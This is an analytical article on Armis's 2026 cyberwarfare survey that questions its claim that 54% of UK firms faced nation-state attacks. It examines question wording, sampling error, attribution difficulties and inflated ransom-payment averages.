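# The Armis survey on state-sponsored cyberattacks against UK firms

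## The Armis report and its terms

On 17 March 2026 Armis, a company that sells cybersecurity software, published its fourth annual report on cyberwarfare, *A World Under Pressure* (2026). Most of it presents survey answers from about 1,900 people with a say over IT in large organisations in six countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Nation State Attacks on UK Firms Amid Cyber Warfare Fears* reported that nation-state attacks had hit 54% of UK companies in the previous year, up from 47% in Armis's previous report. TechRadar ran the story as *Record number of UK businesses hit by nation state attacks*. In Armis's own, narrower wording, the 54% are respondents who called the cyberwarfare threat imminent and said they had had to report an act of cyberwarfare to the authorities.

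TechRadar summarised the findings as three claims: more UK firms are suffering state-sponsored attacks, generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or sound on request) is escalating cyberwarfare, and many firms lack the expertise and budget to run their own AI-powered defences.

The survey's answers about whether a company has money for new security software deserve more trust than its answers about whether a foreign government was behind an intrusion or whether the intruder used AI. An IT manager is well placed to know about the money, but the other two are much harder to establish from inside one company.

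### Armis and what it sells

Yevgeny Dibrov and Nadir Izrael built Armis about a decade ago. Its software monitors every device connected to an organisation's network, including medical equipment and industrial systems, and flags those that pose a security risk, as Lazarus (2026) explained in *Inside the $8 billion cybersecurity acquisition that rescued ServiceNow from the ‘Saaspocalypse’*. Security software usually needs a small program on each computer, but a hospital pump or factory controller often cannot run one. Armis promotes its ability to find such devices without installing anything on them.

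ServiceNow, a large American maker of business software, announced in December 2025 that it would buy Armis. ABA Journal's *ServiceNow acquires Armis in $7.75B cybersecurity deal* gave the second half of 2026 as the expected completion date, but ServiceNow completed the purchase in April 2026, for about $7.75 billion in cash. Armis is now a business unit inside ServiceNow with Dibrov as its general manager, and customers can still buy its main product, Armis Centrix, separately. Armis had finished collecting its survey answers about two weeks before ServiceNow announced the deal, and it published the report while the sale was pending.

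The report also serves as marketing. Its closing pages recommend Armis Centrix by name as the way to manage the risks described earlier, and a full-page advertisement for the product follows. In a blog post published the same day, *Nation-State Attacks Hit Machine Speed* (2026), Armis said that human analysts cannot stop autonomous attackers and that the remedy is "AI-native exposure management", the category of product it sells. On the report's download page, Armis (2026) argued that the cost of being unprepared "now far outweighs the price of safety".

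Armis has a commercial reason to ask about the problems it solves, and some of the questions do so, though this does not make the answers false. When Armis asked about gaps in respondents' security operations, the options included incomplete visibility of connected devices, unmanaged or rogue devices, and trouble identifying "shadow IT" (equipment and software that staff use without the IT department's knowledge). Between 16% and 21% of respondents chose each of these. Armis published these modest figures, along with the 13% who said they had no gaps at all. The effect of its commercial interest is easier to see in the framing, such as the foreword, where Izrael writes of "terrifying speed" and a "total pressure cooker".

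### How the survey worked

Censuswide, a British market research company, surveyed 1,905 IT decision-makers in the UK, the US, Australia, France, Germany and Italy between 24 November and 8 December 2025. They all worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees, so the results do not cover small businesses. About 500 of them, a little over a quarter, were in the UK, as Williams (2026) reported in *UK firms face rising cyberwarfare threat & soaring ransoms*. Armis describes the employers as companies, but it also gives separate results for public bodies, including US federal agencies, so "firms" is a slightly imprecise word for the sample.

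The methodology takes up a few lines. Armis names the professional codes that Censuswide follows and notes that Censuswide is a member of the British Polling Council. In the report, Armis does not explain how Censuswide found the respondents or whether it weighted their answers, and it gives the exact wording of only some questions.

Each respondent answered for a whole organisation, from memory and without any outside check. In the report, Armis's own analysts warn that security leaders may overstate their readiness "to avoid the appearance of professional negligence", and they advise companies to replace "static annual surveys" of their own readiness with simulated attacks. That is sensible advice, though the report is itself based on an annual survey. Respondents may also have a reason to overstate the threat, if a larger budget depends on it, so the answers may not all be biased in the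 same direction.

The report also contains material that did not come from the survey. Boxes headed "Armis Labs Insights" contain opinions and forecasts from the company's threat researchers. The researchers predict, for example, a 115% increase in attacks on satellite ground stations, without explaining how they arrived at the number. In its press release, Armis describes the report as combining a study of IT decision-makers with "proprietary data from Armis Labs". The UK figures, however, come from the survey.

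### State-sponsored attacks and cyberwarfare

A state-sponsored attack, also called a nation-state attack, is a cyberattack that a government carries out, directs or pays for. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, describe Chinese groups that mostly spy for economic, technological and military advantage, Russian groups that also sabotage infrastructure and try to destabilise governments, and North Korean groups that steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges because sanctions have cut the country off from ordinary finance. Any of these groups can target a private company. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, note that state-sponsored attacks regularly strike private infrastructure and often stay below the level at which the victim's government would respond.

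The boundary between state-sponsored attacks and ordinary crime is blurred. Infosecurity Magazine noted in its article on the survey that Russia harbours criminals who attack targets abroad. The definition above covers gangs that take orders or money from a government, but not those it merely tolerates. The attack will usually look the same to the victim in both cases.

Armis uses "cyberwarfare" to mean hostile cyber activity by states, but its report does not define the term precisely and applies it broadly. The chapter titled "The Cost of Cyberwarfare Worsens", for example, is mainly about payments to ransomware attackers, who lock or steal data and demand money, and who are often criminals with no government behind them. Officials describe a condition short of war. In April 2026 the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, spoke of "a space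 between peace and war" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In the survey, 64% of respondents worldwide said that new technologies are making it harder to tell espionage, cybercrime and acts of war apart.

### Attacks, breaches and AI agents

The British government defines an attack as a malicious attempt to access, damage or disrupt a system, and a breach as unauthorised access or changes to data, systems or networks. The Key's *Cyber security glossary* reproduces these definitions for school governors. A fraudulent email is an attack even if the employee who receives it deletes it. If the employee types a password into the page it links to and the sender logs in, the attack becomes a breach.

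Including attempted attacks as well as breaches has a large effect on any count, because large organisations block attempts all the time. Surveys and official bodies do not all use the same definition. NCSC's *Where to Report a Cyber Incident*, the government's reporting service, classes attempts to gain unauthorised access to a system as incidents. Armis asked about both attempts and breaches, and 66% of its UK respondents said their organisation had experienced one or two breaches.

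The report also refers often to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. In an attack, an agent might scan a network for weak points, write code to exploit one and then look for the next machine, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about how to do so. Armis's survey uses the term "AI-led attack" for attacks that AI generated or ran, but its report includes no test a victim could use to recognise one.

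### The National Cyber Security Centre

The government formed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by combining parts of MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, publishes guidance, helps victims respond to serious incidents and leads the country's defence against the most advanced attackers, including states.

The NCSC, which is not a regulator, promised victims free and confidential advice in a 2018 brochure, and said it would pass their information to other organisations only with permission or in highly exceptional circumstances. It asked for reports of severe incidents and welcomed milder ones "for information only". Police forces also take reports, and a company that loses personal data may have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The NCSC's reporting service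 does not forward anything to that office. A British firm that says it has reported an attack "to the authorities" could therefore mean any of several bodies, which collect reports for different purposes.

### How investigators work out who is responsible

Attribution means working out who is behind a cyberattack and how confident investigators can be in the answer. Ransomware gangs commonly identify themselves, but state-backed groups usually do not, and some plant false clues. Investigators therefore have to build a case from many pieces of evidence.

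According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a briefing for the US Congress, investigators first examine how the intruders got in, what malicious software they used, and what they did once inside. They then look at the servers and other infrastructure from which the intruders ran the operation. Next, they consider who would have had a reason to choose this victim, and they compare their findings with outside sources such as security companies' reports and news coverage.

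Adamov and Carlsson give examples of what each kind of evidence can show. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, analysts found malware, domain names and internet addresses that matched earlier North Korean campaigns. Reused code can link a new program to an older one. Language settings, working hours or a target that suits one government's interests may point to a country. Informants sometimes identify the attacker directly. Attackers also make mistakes. The Russian military intelligence officers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics tried to make the operation look like someone else's, but they reused infrastructure that investigators could trace to them.

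Most of these clues can also be innocent or misleading. Different groups use the same hacking tools, some of which anyone can obtain. An internet address in a company's records may belong to an unwitting third party. In April 2026 the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, joined the NCSC and other agencies in warning that several China-linked groups now route their activity through large networks of hacked devices, which hide its origin.

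The WhisperGate attack of January 2022 shows how precisely experts can attribute a cyberattack and how long that can take. A month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers deployed destructive software against Ukrainian government bodies and posed as Polish hackers in messages left on government websites. The security company CrowdStrike saw a resemblance to the earlier work of Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ESET, another security company, also named Sandworm, with varying degrees of confidence. Microsoft first used a provisional label, then in April 2023 attributed the attack to a separate GRU group. In September 2024, an American court unsealed an indictment of five members of Unit 29155, a different unit from Sandworm.

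Adamov and Carlsson later gave the technical evidence to eight machine-learning classifiers, and five of them ranked Sandworm first. ChatGPT also chose Sandworm, giving it a likelihood of 80%, though the likelihoods for its five suspects added up to 330%. The results pointed more strongly to Unit 29155 after the researchers fine-tuned the language model or gave it further intelligence.

The experts did agree throughout that the GRU was responsible, and that would be enough for a company that only wants to know whether a state attacked it. But WhisperGate was a destructive attack on a government on the eve of an invasion, and several leading security companies studied it. A British manufacturer that finds an intruder in its email system has much less evidence, because it sees its own network and little of what the same attacker did elsewhere. It probably also lacks the staff. *Rising From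 the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, explains that a single well-supported attribution takes analysts weeks of focused work.

In practice the firm depends on others. A security company can compare the intrusion with data from its other customers. The NCSC can use GCHQ's intelligence to identify an attacker and check for other victims. But it prioritises incidents by their effect on the national interest, and a contained intrusion at one firm will rarely rank high.

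Even then, there may be no public answer. In *Speaking Without Escalating*, an essay for the London defence think tank RUSI, Klaudia Szabelka argues that attribution is "a legal and political act" as well as a technical judgement. Naming a state can cause diplomatic trouble or expose intelligence sources, so governments tend to hold back. She thinks security companies may have reasons to speak sooner, such as warning their customers, showing off their analytical skill and shaping how people see the threat. For example, in December 2025, after hackers had broken into the Foreign Office, press reports blamed a Chinese group, while a minister maintained that it was "not clear" who had done it, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025).

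In *A World Under Pressure*, Armis's own analysts advise security teams not to dwell on who is behind an attack. They write that playing "the difficult attribution game" can leave blind spots, because a team that prepares only for China may miss a local criminal group that uses the same methods.

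## What the 54% figure measures

Armis gives the UK figure in one sentence of its regional findings. British respondents were the second most likely of any country's to say that the cyberwarfare threat is imminent and that they "have already had to report an act of cyberwarfare to authorities". The 54% is about 270 of the 500 UK respondents. They told Censuswide, in effect, that their organisation had contacted some public body about something they regarded as cyberwarfare. The sentence does not include the dates of these reports, the names of any attackers or the authorities' conclusions.

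### How the press retold it

Journalists shortened the sentence and made it a larger claim. Williams, writing for the trade site SecurityBrief UK the day after publication, mentioned the reports to the authorities but left out the belief that the threat is imminent. The article opened with a rise in "suspected nation-state cyberattacks". Infosecurity Magazine also left out that the attacks were only suspected and dated them to "last year", and TechRadar added the claim of a record. SC Media then summarised TechRadar's article, writing that 54% of UK companies had experienced a state-sponsored attack in the previous year, without mentioning that the figure concerned reports to the authorities.

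Part of the change comes from the word "report". Armis used it to mean notifying an authority. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of IT decision-makers "reporting state-sponsored attacks" and TechRadar of companies that "reported suffering" one, where it means little more than telling a survey company. Contacting the police takes more effort than answering a survey, so the press versions left out the most concrete part of the answer.

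Armis's sentence does not show that any attack succeeded, because a firm can also report a failed attempt or a suspected intrusion.

Whether respondents were reporting state attacks depends on what they understood by "cyberwarfare". Armis's first report on the subject (Armis, 2022) defined it as cyberattacks "causing comparable harm to actual warfare and/or disrupting vital systems or services", with espionage, sabotage, propaganda and intimidation among the possible aims. The definition does not mention governments, so a criminal gang's ransomware attack on a hospital's booking system would satisfy it. Security Boulevard's *Organizations Preparing for Cyberwar* (2023) called the definition "arguably broad", and InCyber's *we are at cyberwar really* agreed and found the report somewhat overdramatic. Armis does not say whether Censuswide has ever shown respondents this definition. If it has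 not, respondents have had to decide for themselves what counts.

Armis also does not tie the UK figure to 2025 or any other period, although it specifies "the past 12 months" for its question about AI-led attacks. If respondents were thinking of any report their organisation had ever made, the share would tend to rise from one survey to the next, because a firm that reported an attack in 2023 could still say so in 2025. The share could then rise from 47% to 54% in a year with fewer attacks than the one before, as long as some firms were reporting for the first time.

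Some of these changes may have come from Armis rather than the journalists. Williams, Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar all quote the same remark by Nadir Izrael and give UK figures that are not in Armis's global report, such as the 92% who were concerned about cyberwarfare, so they had probably received separate UK material from the company. In its global press release, however, Armis kept the longer wording, writing that half of all respondents considered the threat imminent and had had to report an act of cyberwarfare. It did not claim that states had attacked half of all organisations.

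### Two claims in one question

The statement combines a belief with an action. Survey designers call such questions double-barrelled and try to avoid them, because a single answer cannot show which part the respondent had in mind. One IT manager may have reported an intrusion in 2023 but think the danger has since passed, while another may expect an attack any day but never have reported one. Each could agree with only half of the statement, so neither should be counted in the 54%.

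Armis printed the exact wording of some questions but not this one, and the report does not come with the questionnaire or Censuswide's data tables. Censuswide may have asked people to agree or disagree with the whole sentence, or it may have asked two questions and left Armis to count those who said yes to both. It may also have asked only about reporting, and Armis may have added the imminent threat when it wrote up the answers.

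Earlier versions of the figure do not settle this question. In its first UK report, Armis (2022) wrote that 42% of security professionals had needed to report an incident of cyberwarfare, without mentioning an imminent threat. Knowles (2024), in *UK IT leaders skeptical of government's ability to thwart cyberwarfare*, likewise described the next UK figure, 49%, only as firms that had reported incidents.

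The 2025 figure, 47%, was reported in two ways. SecurityBrief UK's *UK firms face rising cyberwarfare threats & GBP £14.2m costs* (2025) reported that 47% called the threat imminent and that "a similar proportion" had notified the authorities. Raywood's *UK Businesses Concerned on Geopolitical Events and Related Attacks* combined the two into a single claim. Armis' *Warfare Without Borders* (2025) reported only that 29% of Italian respondents "agree that the threat is imminent", apparently in response to the same item. The word "agree" suggests that respondents accepted or rejected a single statement, though that is a guess.

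The 54% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of how many respondents had reported something. If everyone took the sentence literally, the true share is at least 54%, since some who had made a report will have disagreed that the threat was imminent. If people agreed because they felt threatened, the true share is lower. The second problem seems more serious, because almost everyone in the UK sample felt threatened, with 92% concerned about cyberwarfare and 80% saying that geopolitical tensions had increased the threat. If 40% had made a report, and a quarter of the rest agreed only because they believed the threat was imminent, 55% would have agreed with the statement.

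### The UK series

TechRadar's "record" is correct as a percentage, since 54% is the highest of the four UK figures published since Armis began these surveys in 2022. However, more people gave this answer in the first survey than in any later one, about 420 of 1,003 respondents (42%).

| Report | Survey dates | UK figure | UK respondents | Size of employer | Countries | Wording of the UK figure |
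|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | September–October 2022 | 42% | 1,003 | More than 100 employees | 14 | Had to report an incident of cyberwarfare |
| 2024 | October 2023 and February 2024 | 49% | Not published | More than 1,000 in the first survey, not stated for the second | 6 | Firms have reported cyberwarfare incidents |
| 2025 | December 2024 | 47% | About 500 (estimate) | 1,000 or more | 6 | Threat is imminent, and had to report an act of cyberwarfare |
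| 2026 | November–December 2025 | 54% | 500 | 1,000 or more | 6 | Threat is imminent, and had to report an act of cyberwarfare |

The 42% is a poor starting point for a trend because it comes from a survey that included firms with little more than 100 employees, and large organisations tend to report more breaches. In Armis' *The Invisible Front Line* (2024), 32% of organisations with 1,750 to 1,999 employees reported more than two breaches, compared with 19% of those with 1,000 to 1,249. Dropping the smaller firms therefore probably raised the UK figure, regardless of any change in attacks.

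The mix of respondents also changed. In 2022 only about a fifth of the worldwide sample were chief information, technology or information security officers. IT project managers made up 30%, and the sample also included 416 web developers and 229 computer support specialists. Some people in these jobs would have had little reason to know what their employer had reported to the police.

The 2024 report combines two surveys. The first covered 1,603 IT decision-makers in France, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the second covered 1,003 "IT and cybersecurity professionals" in the UK, the US, Canada, France and Germany. Armis adds them together and calls all 2,600 respondents IT decision-makers. Armis does not say which questions belonged to which survey, and the UK figure of 49% does not appear in the text of the report. Knowles also reported that 19% of the UK respondents were unsure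 whom to contact about suspicious activity, which seems inconsistent with the claim that half of their firms had already contacted the authorities.

Only the last two surveys match closely. Censuswide carried out both in the same six countries, at the same time of year and among organisations of the same size, and the published wording is the same. Armis did not give the number of UK respondents for 2025, but it can be estimated from a chart of ransom payments in that report. The chart shows 0.2% of UK respondents in one category, which would be one person in 500. The same reasoning gives 500 respondents in the US, 200 in Australia (0.5%) and 600 in France, Germany and Italy together (0.17%). The four figures add up to 1,800, the approximate total that Armis reported.

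A record high in a series of four surveys is also weak evidence of a trend. If the results differed only because of random sampling, the latest figure would still be the highest one time in four.

### Sampling error

A survey of 500 people will rarely match the whole population exactly, even if the researchers choose them at random. The usual margin of error gives a range around the survey's figure that would contain the true figure in about 95% of such surveys. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 500, that is about 4.4 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49.6% to 58.4%. Because this range extends below 50%, it is not quite certain that more than half of the respondents' peers would give this answer.

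A comparison between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because both figures can be off. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(4.4² + 4.4²), or about 6.2 points. The 7-point rise from 47% to 54% is slightly larger. If there had been no real change, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 40.

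That is reasonable evidence of a rise, but the margin is small enough that rounding alone could remove it, since the unrounded gap between 47% and 54% could be barely 6 points. Armis also compares dozens of answers with the previous year's, both worldwide and by country and industry, and a few of these comparisons will pass the one-in-40 mark by luck. Journalists and press officers naturally pick out the largest changes.

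The claim of a record rests on a 5-point rise from the earlier high of 49%. If the 2024 report also had about 500 UK respondents, that rise is within the 6.2-point margin of error. Armis would have needed more than 1,600 UK respondents that year for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and the two surveys together had 2,600 respondents across six countries. The figures therefore do not show that more firms had reported cyberwarfare by late 2025 than by early 2024.

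### Opt-in panels

This arithmetic assumes a random sample, in which every IT decision-maker at a large British organisation had a known chance of selection. No public list of such people exists, so survey companies usually use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small payment. Censuswide most likely used one here, though Armis does not confirm it.

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. It does not account for the possibility that people who join panels differ from those who do not, which a larger sample would not fix. Some panel members also answer carelessly or make up answers. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in samples it tested gave bogus answers, and found that these people tended to answer positively whatever the question. In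 a later Pew experiment, 12% of respondents under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Pew was studying the general public, so its percentages may not carry over to IT managers. But panel members in surveys of professionals also have a reason to falsely claim a suitable job, because they want the payment. Survey companies try to catch these people with trap questions and by checking how fast they answer. Armis does not say which checks Censuswide used for this survey.

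People who agree with everything would inflate the UK figure. If one respondent in ten did so, the figure among the rest would be 49%. A constant share of such people would distort the comparison between years much less, because it would raise both figures by a similar amount. But the rise only just exceeds the margin, so a small change in the panel would matter. Two more such people in every hundred respondents would add about one point, and without that point the rise would no longer exceed the margin.

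### Sudden jumps in other answers

Some of the other survey answers changed far more than attacks or opinions probably did. Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the share of respondents worldwide who were concerned about the impact of cyberwarfare on their organisation rose from 54% to 87%. Armis called this "a monumental shift" and attributed it to geopolitical uncertainty and, above all, AI. Two other answers jumped by a similar amount over the same period, and all three barely changed afterwards.

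| Respondents worldwide who... | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were concerned about the impact of cyberwarfare on their organisation | 54% | 87% | 89% |
| Said geopolitical tensions had increased the threat | 41% | 77% | 78% |
| Expected cyberwarfare to target the media | 42% | 75% | 74% |

At least two of the questions seem to have changed. In the first survey, 64% agreed with a statement about the war in Ukraine. In the 2024 report, 41% said the threat had increased because of tensions "with China, Russia and their proxies". A year later, 77% agreed that tensions "globally" had created a greater threat, a broader statement that is easier to accept. These figures track the changes in wording at least as closely as they track events. On the media, Armis first reported a belief that cyberwarfare "could" target them, and later a belief that it would increasingly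 target institutions representing the free press and independent thinking.

The respondents also changed. Australia and Italy replaced Singapore and Canada, and the professionals from the second 2024 survey dropped out. Replacing two of six countries could hardly move an answer by more than 30 points on its own, but a new mix of respondents and new questions together might. Armis nevertheless described the rise from 41% to 77% as "a stark increase", and its download page for the 2026 report still sets the 54% who were concerned in 2024 beside the 89% in 2026 as if the two were comparable. Any trend that spans the change between the 2024 and 2025 reports is suspect, including the UK figure's small fall from 49% to 47%.

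For its 2025 report, Armis asked respondents to choose up to three of the biggest cybersecurity threats to their organisation. Only 10% of respondents worldwide chose nation-state attacks. Data breaches came first with 44%, followed by phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) with 41%, and malware and AI-powered attacks with 37% each. Yet 47% of UK respondents in the same survey apparently said they had already had to report an act of cyberwarfare. One would expect a company that had reported a foreign government's attack to the authorities to rank that danger higher.

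The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Phishing and malware are methods, while "nation-state" describes an attacker, and a state can use either method. A respondent whose firm had received a Russian phishing email could sensibly choose "phishing". A further 17% chose espionage or sabotage, which may include state activity. Still, respondents have given state attacks low priority since the series began. In 2022, preventing a nation-state attack came last among the security priorities of respondents worldwide, and 45% of them said they had reported an act of cyberwarfare.

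### Comparisons between countries

The 2026 figure was 72% in Australia, 54% in the UK, and 43% across the UK, France, Germany and Italy combined. The last three must therefore average well below the UK. If they again supplied about 600 respondents in total, their combined figure was about 34%. These differences are far too large to be sampling error, even with only about 200 Australian respondents.

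Differences in reporting rules and translation may help explain why the Australian figure is twice the French, German and Italian ones, though Australian organisations might really suffer twice as many state-sponsored attacks. A respondent who "had to report" an attack may have been obeying the law, and Armis notes that Australia was the first country to require disclosure of ransomware payments within 72 hours. An Australian IT manager who made such a disclosure, and who thinks of ransomware as cyberwarfare, could truthfully count it. The word for "cyberwarfare" may also sound more or less military in French, German or Italian than in English.

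Australian respondents were also the most likely of any nationality to be concerned about cyberwarfare (95%) and to say that their organisation had strengthened its defences against states (84%). These figures could mean that Australia was under unusual pressure, or equally that its respondents were readier to agree with whatever statement Censuswide presented.

The American figures fit poorly with a steady escalation in state attacks. In 2022, Armis reported that 63% of US respondents had reported an act of cyberwarfare to the authorities, against 33% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the 2026 report, the UK's 54% was second only to Australia's figure, so the US figure was at most 54%, a fall of at least 9 points. Treating the British rise since 2022 as proof of more state attacks would mean treating the American fall as proof of fewer. The change in the sample and the wording is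 a better explanation of both.

Among 100 respondents from US federal agencies, which are obvious targets for foreign spies, Armis (2026) found that 57% considered the threat imminent and had had to report an act of cyberwarfare. The margin of error for a sample this small is almost 10 points, so the result is indistinguishable from the UK's 54%. If the question measured exposure to state attacks well, one might expect a clearer gap between US federal agencies and a general sample of large British employers.

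Small groups also produce large swings. In the 2026 report, the figure for one industry rose from 37% to 53%, which Armis called "a massive jump". The company does not give the number of respondents in each industry. If there were 75 in that industry each year, the margin of error for the change would be about 16 points, as large as the rise itself.

### The case for taking the figure seriously

The question has an advantage over most of the survey because it includes something that a company either did or did not do. Respondents may exaggerate how worried or well prepared they are, but an IT manager should remember a call to the police or the NCSC. The answers have resembled a record of events more than a measure of mood, since the UK reporting figure changed by only 2 points between the 2024 and 2025 reports while worldwide concern rose by 33.

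The latest rise also comes from the two surveys that are easiest to compare, and it is larger than chance would readily produce. The share of IT decision-makers at large British organisations who say they have reported cyberwarfare therefore probably rose somewhat in the year to late 2025. They may have faced more attacks, but they may also have become more willing to notify the authorities, or quicker to attribute an intrusion to a government after a year of news about hostile states.

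The number of state-sponsored attacks could be higher than the answers suggest. Companies cannot report intrusions they have not noticed, and spies try to stay hidden. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputation. In the 2024 report, Armis said that many organisations under-report attacks, and 49% of its respondents claimed to have complete visibility of the devices on their networks. The survey therefore probably misses some state attacks, but some of the attacks it does count may not have come from states. There is no way to tell from the survey which error is larger.

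The bodies that received the reports are better placed to judge, although their counts cover different things. For example, the head of the NCSC spoke in June 2026 of 200 attacks by hostile states over five months, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026).

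## Ransom payments reported in the same survey

Armis also asked respondents what their companies pay ransomware attackers. The answers help show how reliable the respondents are, because other companies publish ransom figures to compare them with, while reports of cyberwarfare are much harder to check. Britain has no complete record of ransom payments, though the government plans new reporting rules, so the comparison has to use other surveys and the records of firms that negotiate with attackers.

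According to Williams, UK respondents put their average ransom payment at £7.71 million, up from £5.6 million a year earlier. Among them, 44% said their average payment exceeded their annual cybersecurity budget, compared with 52% of respondents worldwide.

### A few answers supply much of the average

For 2026, Armis published only an average for each country, but the 2025 report has more detail. Respondents to the 2025 survey answered the question "When making a ransomware payout, how much does your company pay on average?" by choosing from a list of bands. The question had no time limit, so a payment from any year could count. The table uses the UK answers and assumes 500 respondents. Each band's estimated total is the number of people who chose it multiplied by the band's midpoint.

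| Average payment | Share of UK respondents | People | Midpoint | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £395,000 | 1% | 5 | £0.2m | £1m |
| £395,000–£790,000 | 7% | 35 | £0.6m | £21m |
| £790,000–£1.58m | 10% | 50 | £1.2m | £59m |
| £1.58m–£3.95m | 8% | 40 | £2.8m | £111m |
| £3.95m–£7.9m | 12% | 60 | £5.9m | £356m |
| £7.9m–£23.7m | 6% | 30 | £15.8m | £474m |
| £23.7m–£39.5m | 5% | 25 | £31.6m | £790m |
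| Over £39.5m | 0.2% | 1 | £39.5m (minimum) | £40m |

About 246 people, or 49% of the UK sample, gave an amount. The amounts add up to roughly £1.85 billion, an average of £7.5 million each. The 25 people in the £23.7–39.5 million band account for 43% of that total.

The midpoint estimate of £7.5 million does not match Armis's published average of £5.6 million. Armis's figure is possible, since the average would be about £5 million if everyone had paid the lowest amount in their band, but most payments would have to be close to that minimum. Rounding in the percentages is too small to explain the difference. The same midpoint method gives €8.6 million for the column headed "Europe", very close to Armis's €8.5 million, so Armis may have calculated the UK average differently or made a mistake. The report appears to contain at least one mistake elsewhere, since it has exactly the same average,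 €10,156,617, for financial companies in the EU and for utilities in the US and Australia.

The 25 people affect the average just as much if £5.6 million is correct. They paid at least £23.7 million each, and together their payments make up at least 43% of the total implied by that average. Without them, the average would be no more than about £3.6 million.

The mismatch also casts doubt on the reported rise. If the 2025 average was really £7.5 million, it rose only slightly, to £7.71 million, in 2026. Armis wrote that the average payment "continues to climb across regions", but its 2026 averages for France, Italy and Germany were €8.29 million, €8.29 million and €8.7 million, about the same as the previous year's €8.5 million for Europe. Even if the UK average did rise by £2.1 million, 17 of the 500 respondents could account for it by choosing the £23.7–39.5 million band instead of one around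 £1 million.

Averages for single industries are even less reliable. SecurityBrief UK reported an average ransom payment of £14.2 million for British transport and logistics companies in 2025. If 30 of the 500 respondents worked in the industry and half of their companies had paid, about five companies in the £23.7–39.5 million band could produce that average.

### Why surveys tend to overstate losses

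*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, explains why this happens so often. It begins with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female sexual partners as women report male ones. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the true averages must be the same. Most of the gap comes from a small fraction of men who claim very high numbers, such as 100.

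A few victims of cybercrime lose far more than the rest, so a sample can represent the population well and still include very few of the people who account for most of the money. Errors also tend to push the average up, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no upper limit on exaggeration. In a 2006 American survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the researchers discarded two doubtful answers that would have tripled the estimate of national losses.

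Florêncio and Herley examined cybercrime surveys and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". They proposed dividing the average by the median, the amount that half of the victims exceed. A high ratio means that a few answers dominate the average. They advised readers to discard any estimate published without a median or another measure of how much a few answers dominate, which would rule out Armis's averages.

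Some of their criticism does not apply here. They mostly objected to surveys that estimate a whole country's losses from a handful of victims. Armis did not do this, and about half of its UK respondents gave an amount. The bands also limit how far most people can exaggerate.

The median UK payment in the 2025 survey falls in the £1.58–3.95 million band and is probably around £3.5 million, so the mean is only about twice the median. Florêncio and Herley give a ratio of about four for American household wealth. By their test, a few huge answers are not the main problem with Armis's figures. The median is also very high, and would still be very high without the largest answers.

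### What other companies found

*The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by the British security company Sophos, covers 120 British organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 66% of cases, and 18% of organisations paid and got their data back. If the 18% refers only to victims with encrypted data, as it does in Sophos's global report, about 14 organisations paid. Sophos published neither a median nor a mean payment for the UK, perhaps because 14 is too few. The median UK demand was $2.5 million, the highest of any country.

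Armis's £7.71 million is about $10.3 million at the rate Infosecurity Magazine used. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide median payment of $769,000, based on 530 organisations. Sophos gave no mean payment there either. The median is a fairer comparison with the £3.5 million (about $4.7 million) estimated from Armis's 2025 chart, and that estimate is six times as high.

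Coveware negotiates with attackers for victims, so it sees the payments itself. In the second quarter of 2026, its clients paid an average of $1,880,612 and a median of $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The average was 12.5 times the median because a few victims, notably law firms, had paid very large sums. The average had nearly tripled in three months while the median halved. Real ransoms can therefore follow the pattern Florêncio and Herley describe.

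*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reported a still lower average of $321,000 from GuidePoint, another firm that handles negotiations. GuidePoint had only 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026, and about six of those clients paid.

Small payments are almost absent from Armis's data. In Sophos's worldwide survey, 42% of payments were below $500,000. Armis's lowest UK band ends at £395,000, the equivalent of $500,000, but only about 2% of the 246 UK respondents who gave an amount chose it. The wording of the options may be partly responsible. Only the lowest and highest bands required typing in a figure, and just six respondents chose either one. Respondents in a hurry may have preferred an option they could click.

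### Did half of large British companies pay?

The share of respondents who said their company had paid a ransom is as hard to believe as the amounts. Armis's 2025 chart, weighted by the estimated size of each country's sample, implies that about 54% of respondents worldwide worked for a company that had paid. In the same report, 67% said their company had had at least one breach, so about four in five of the companies with a breach would have paid.

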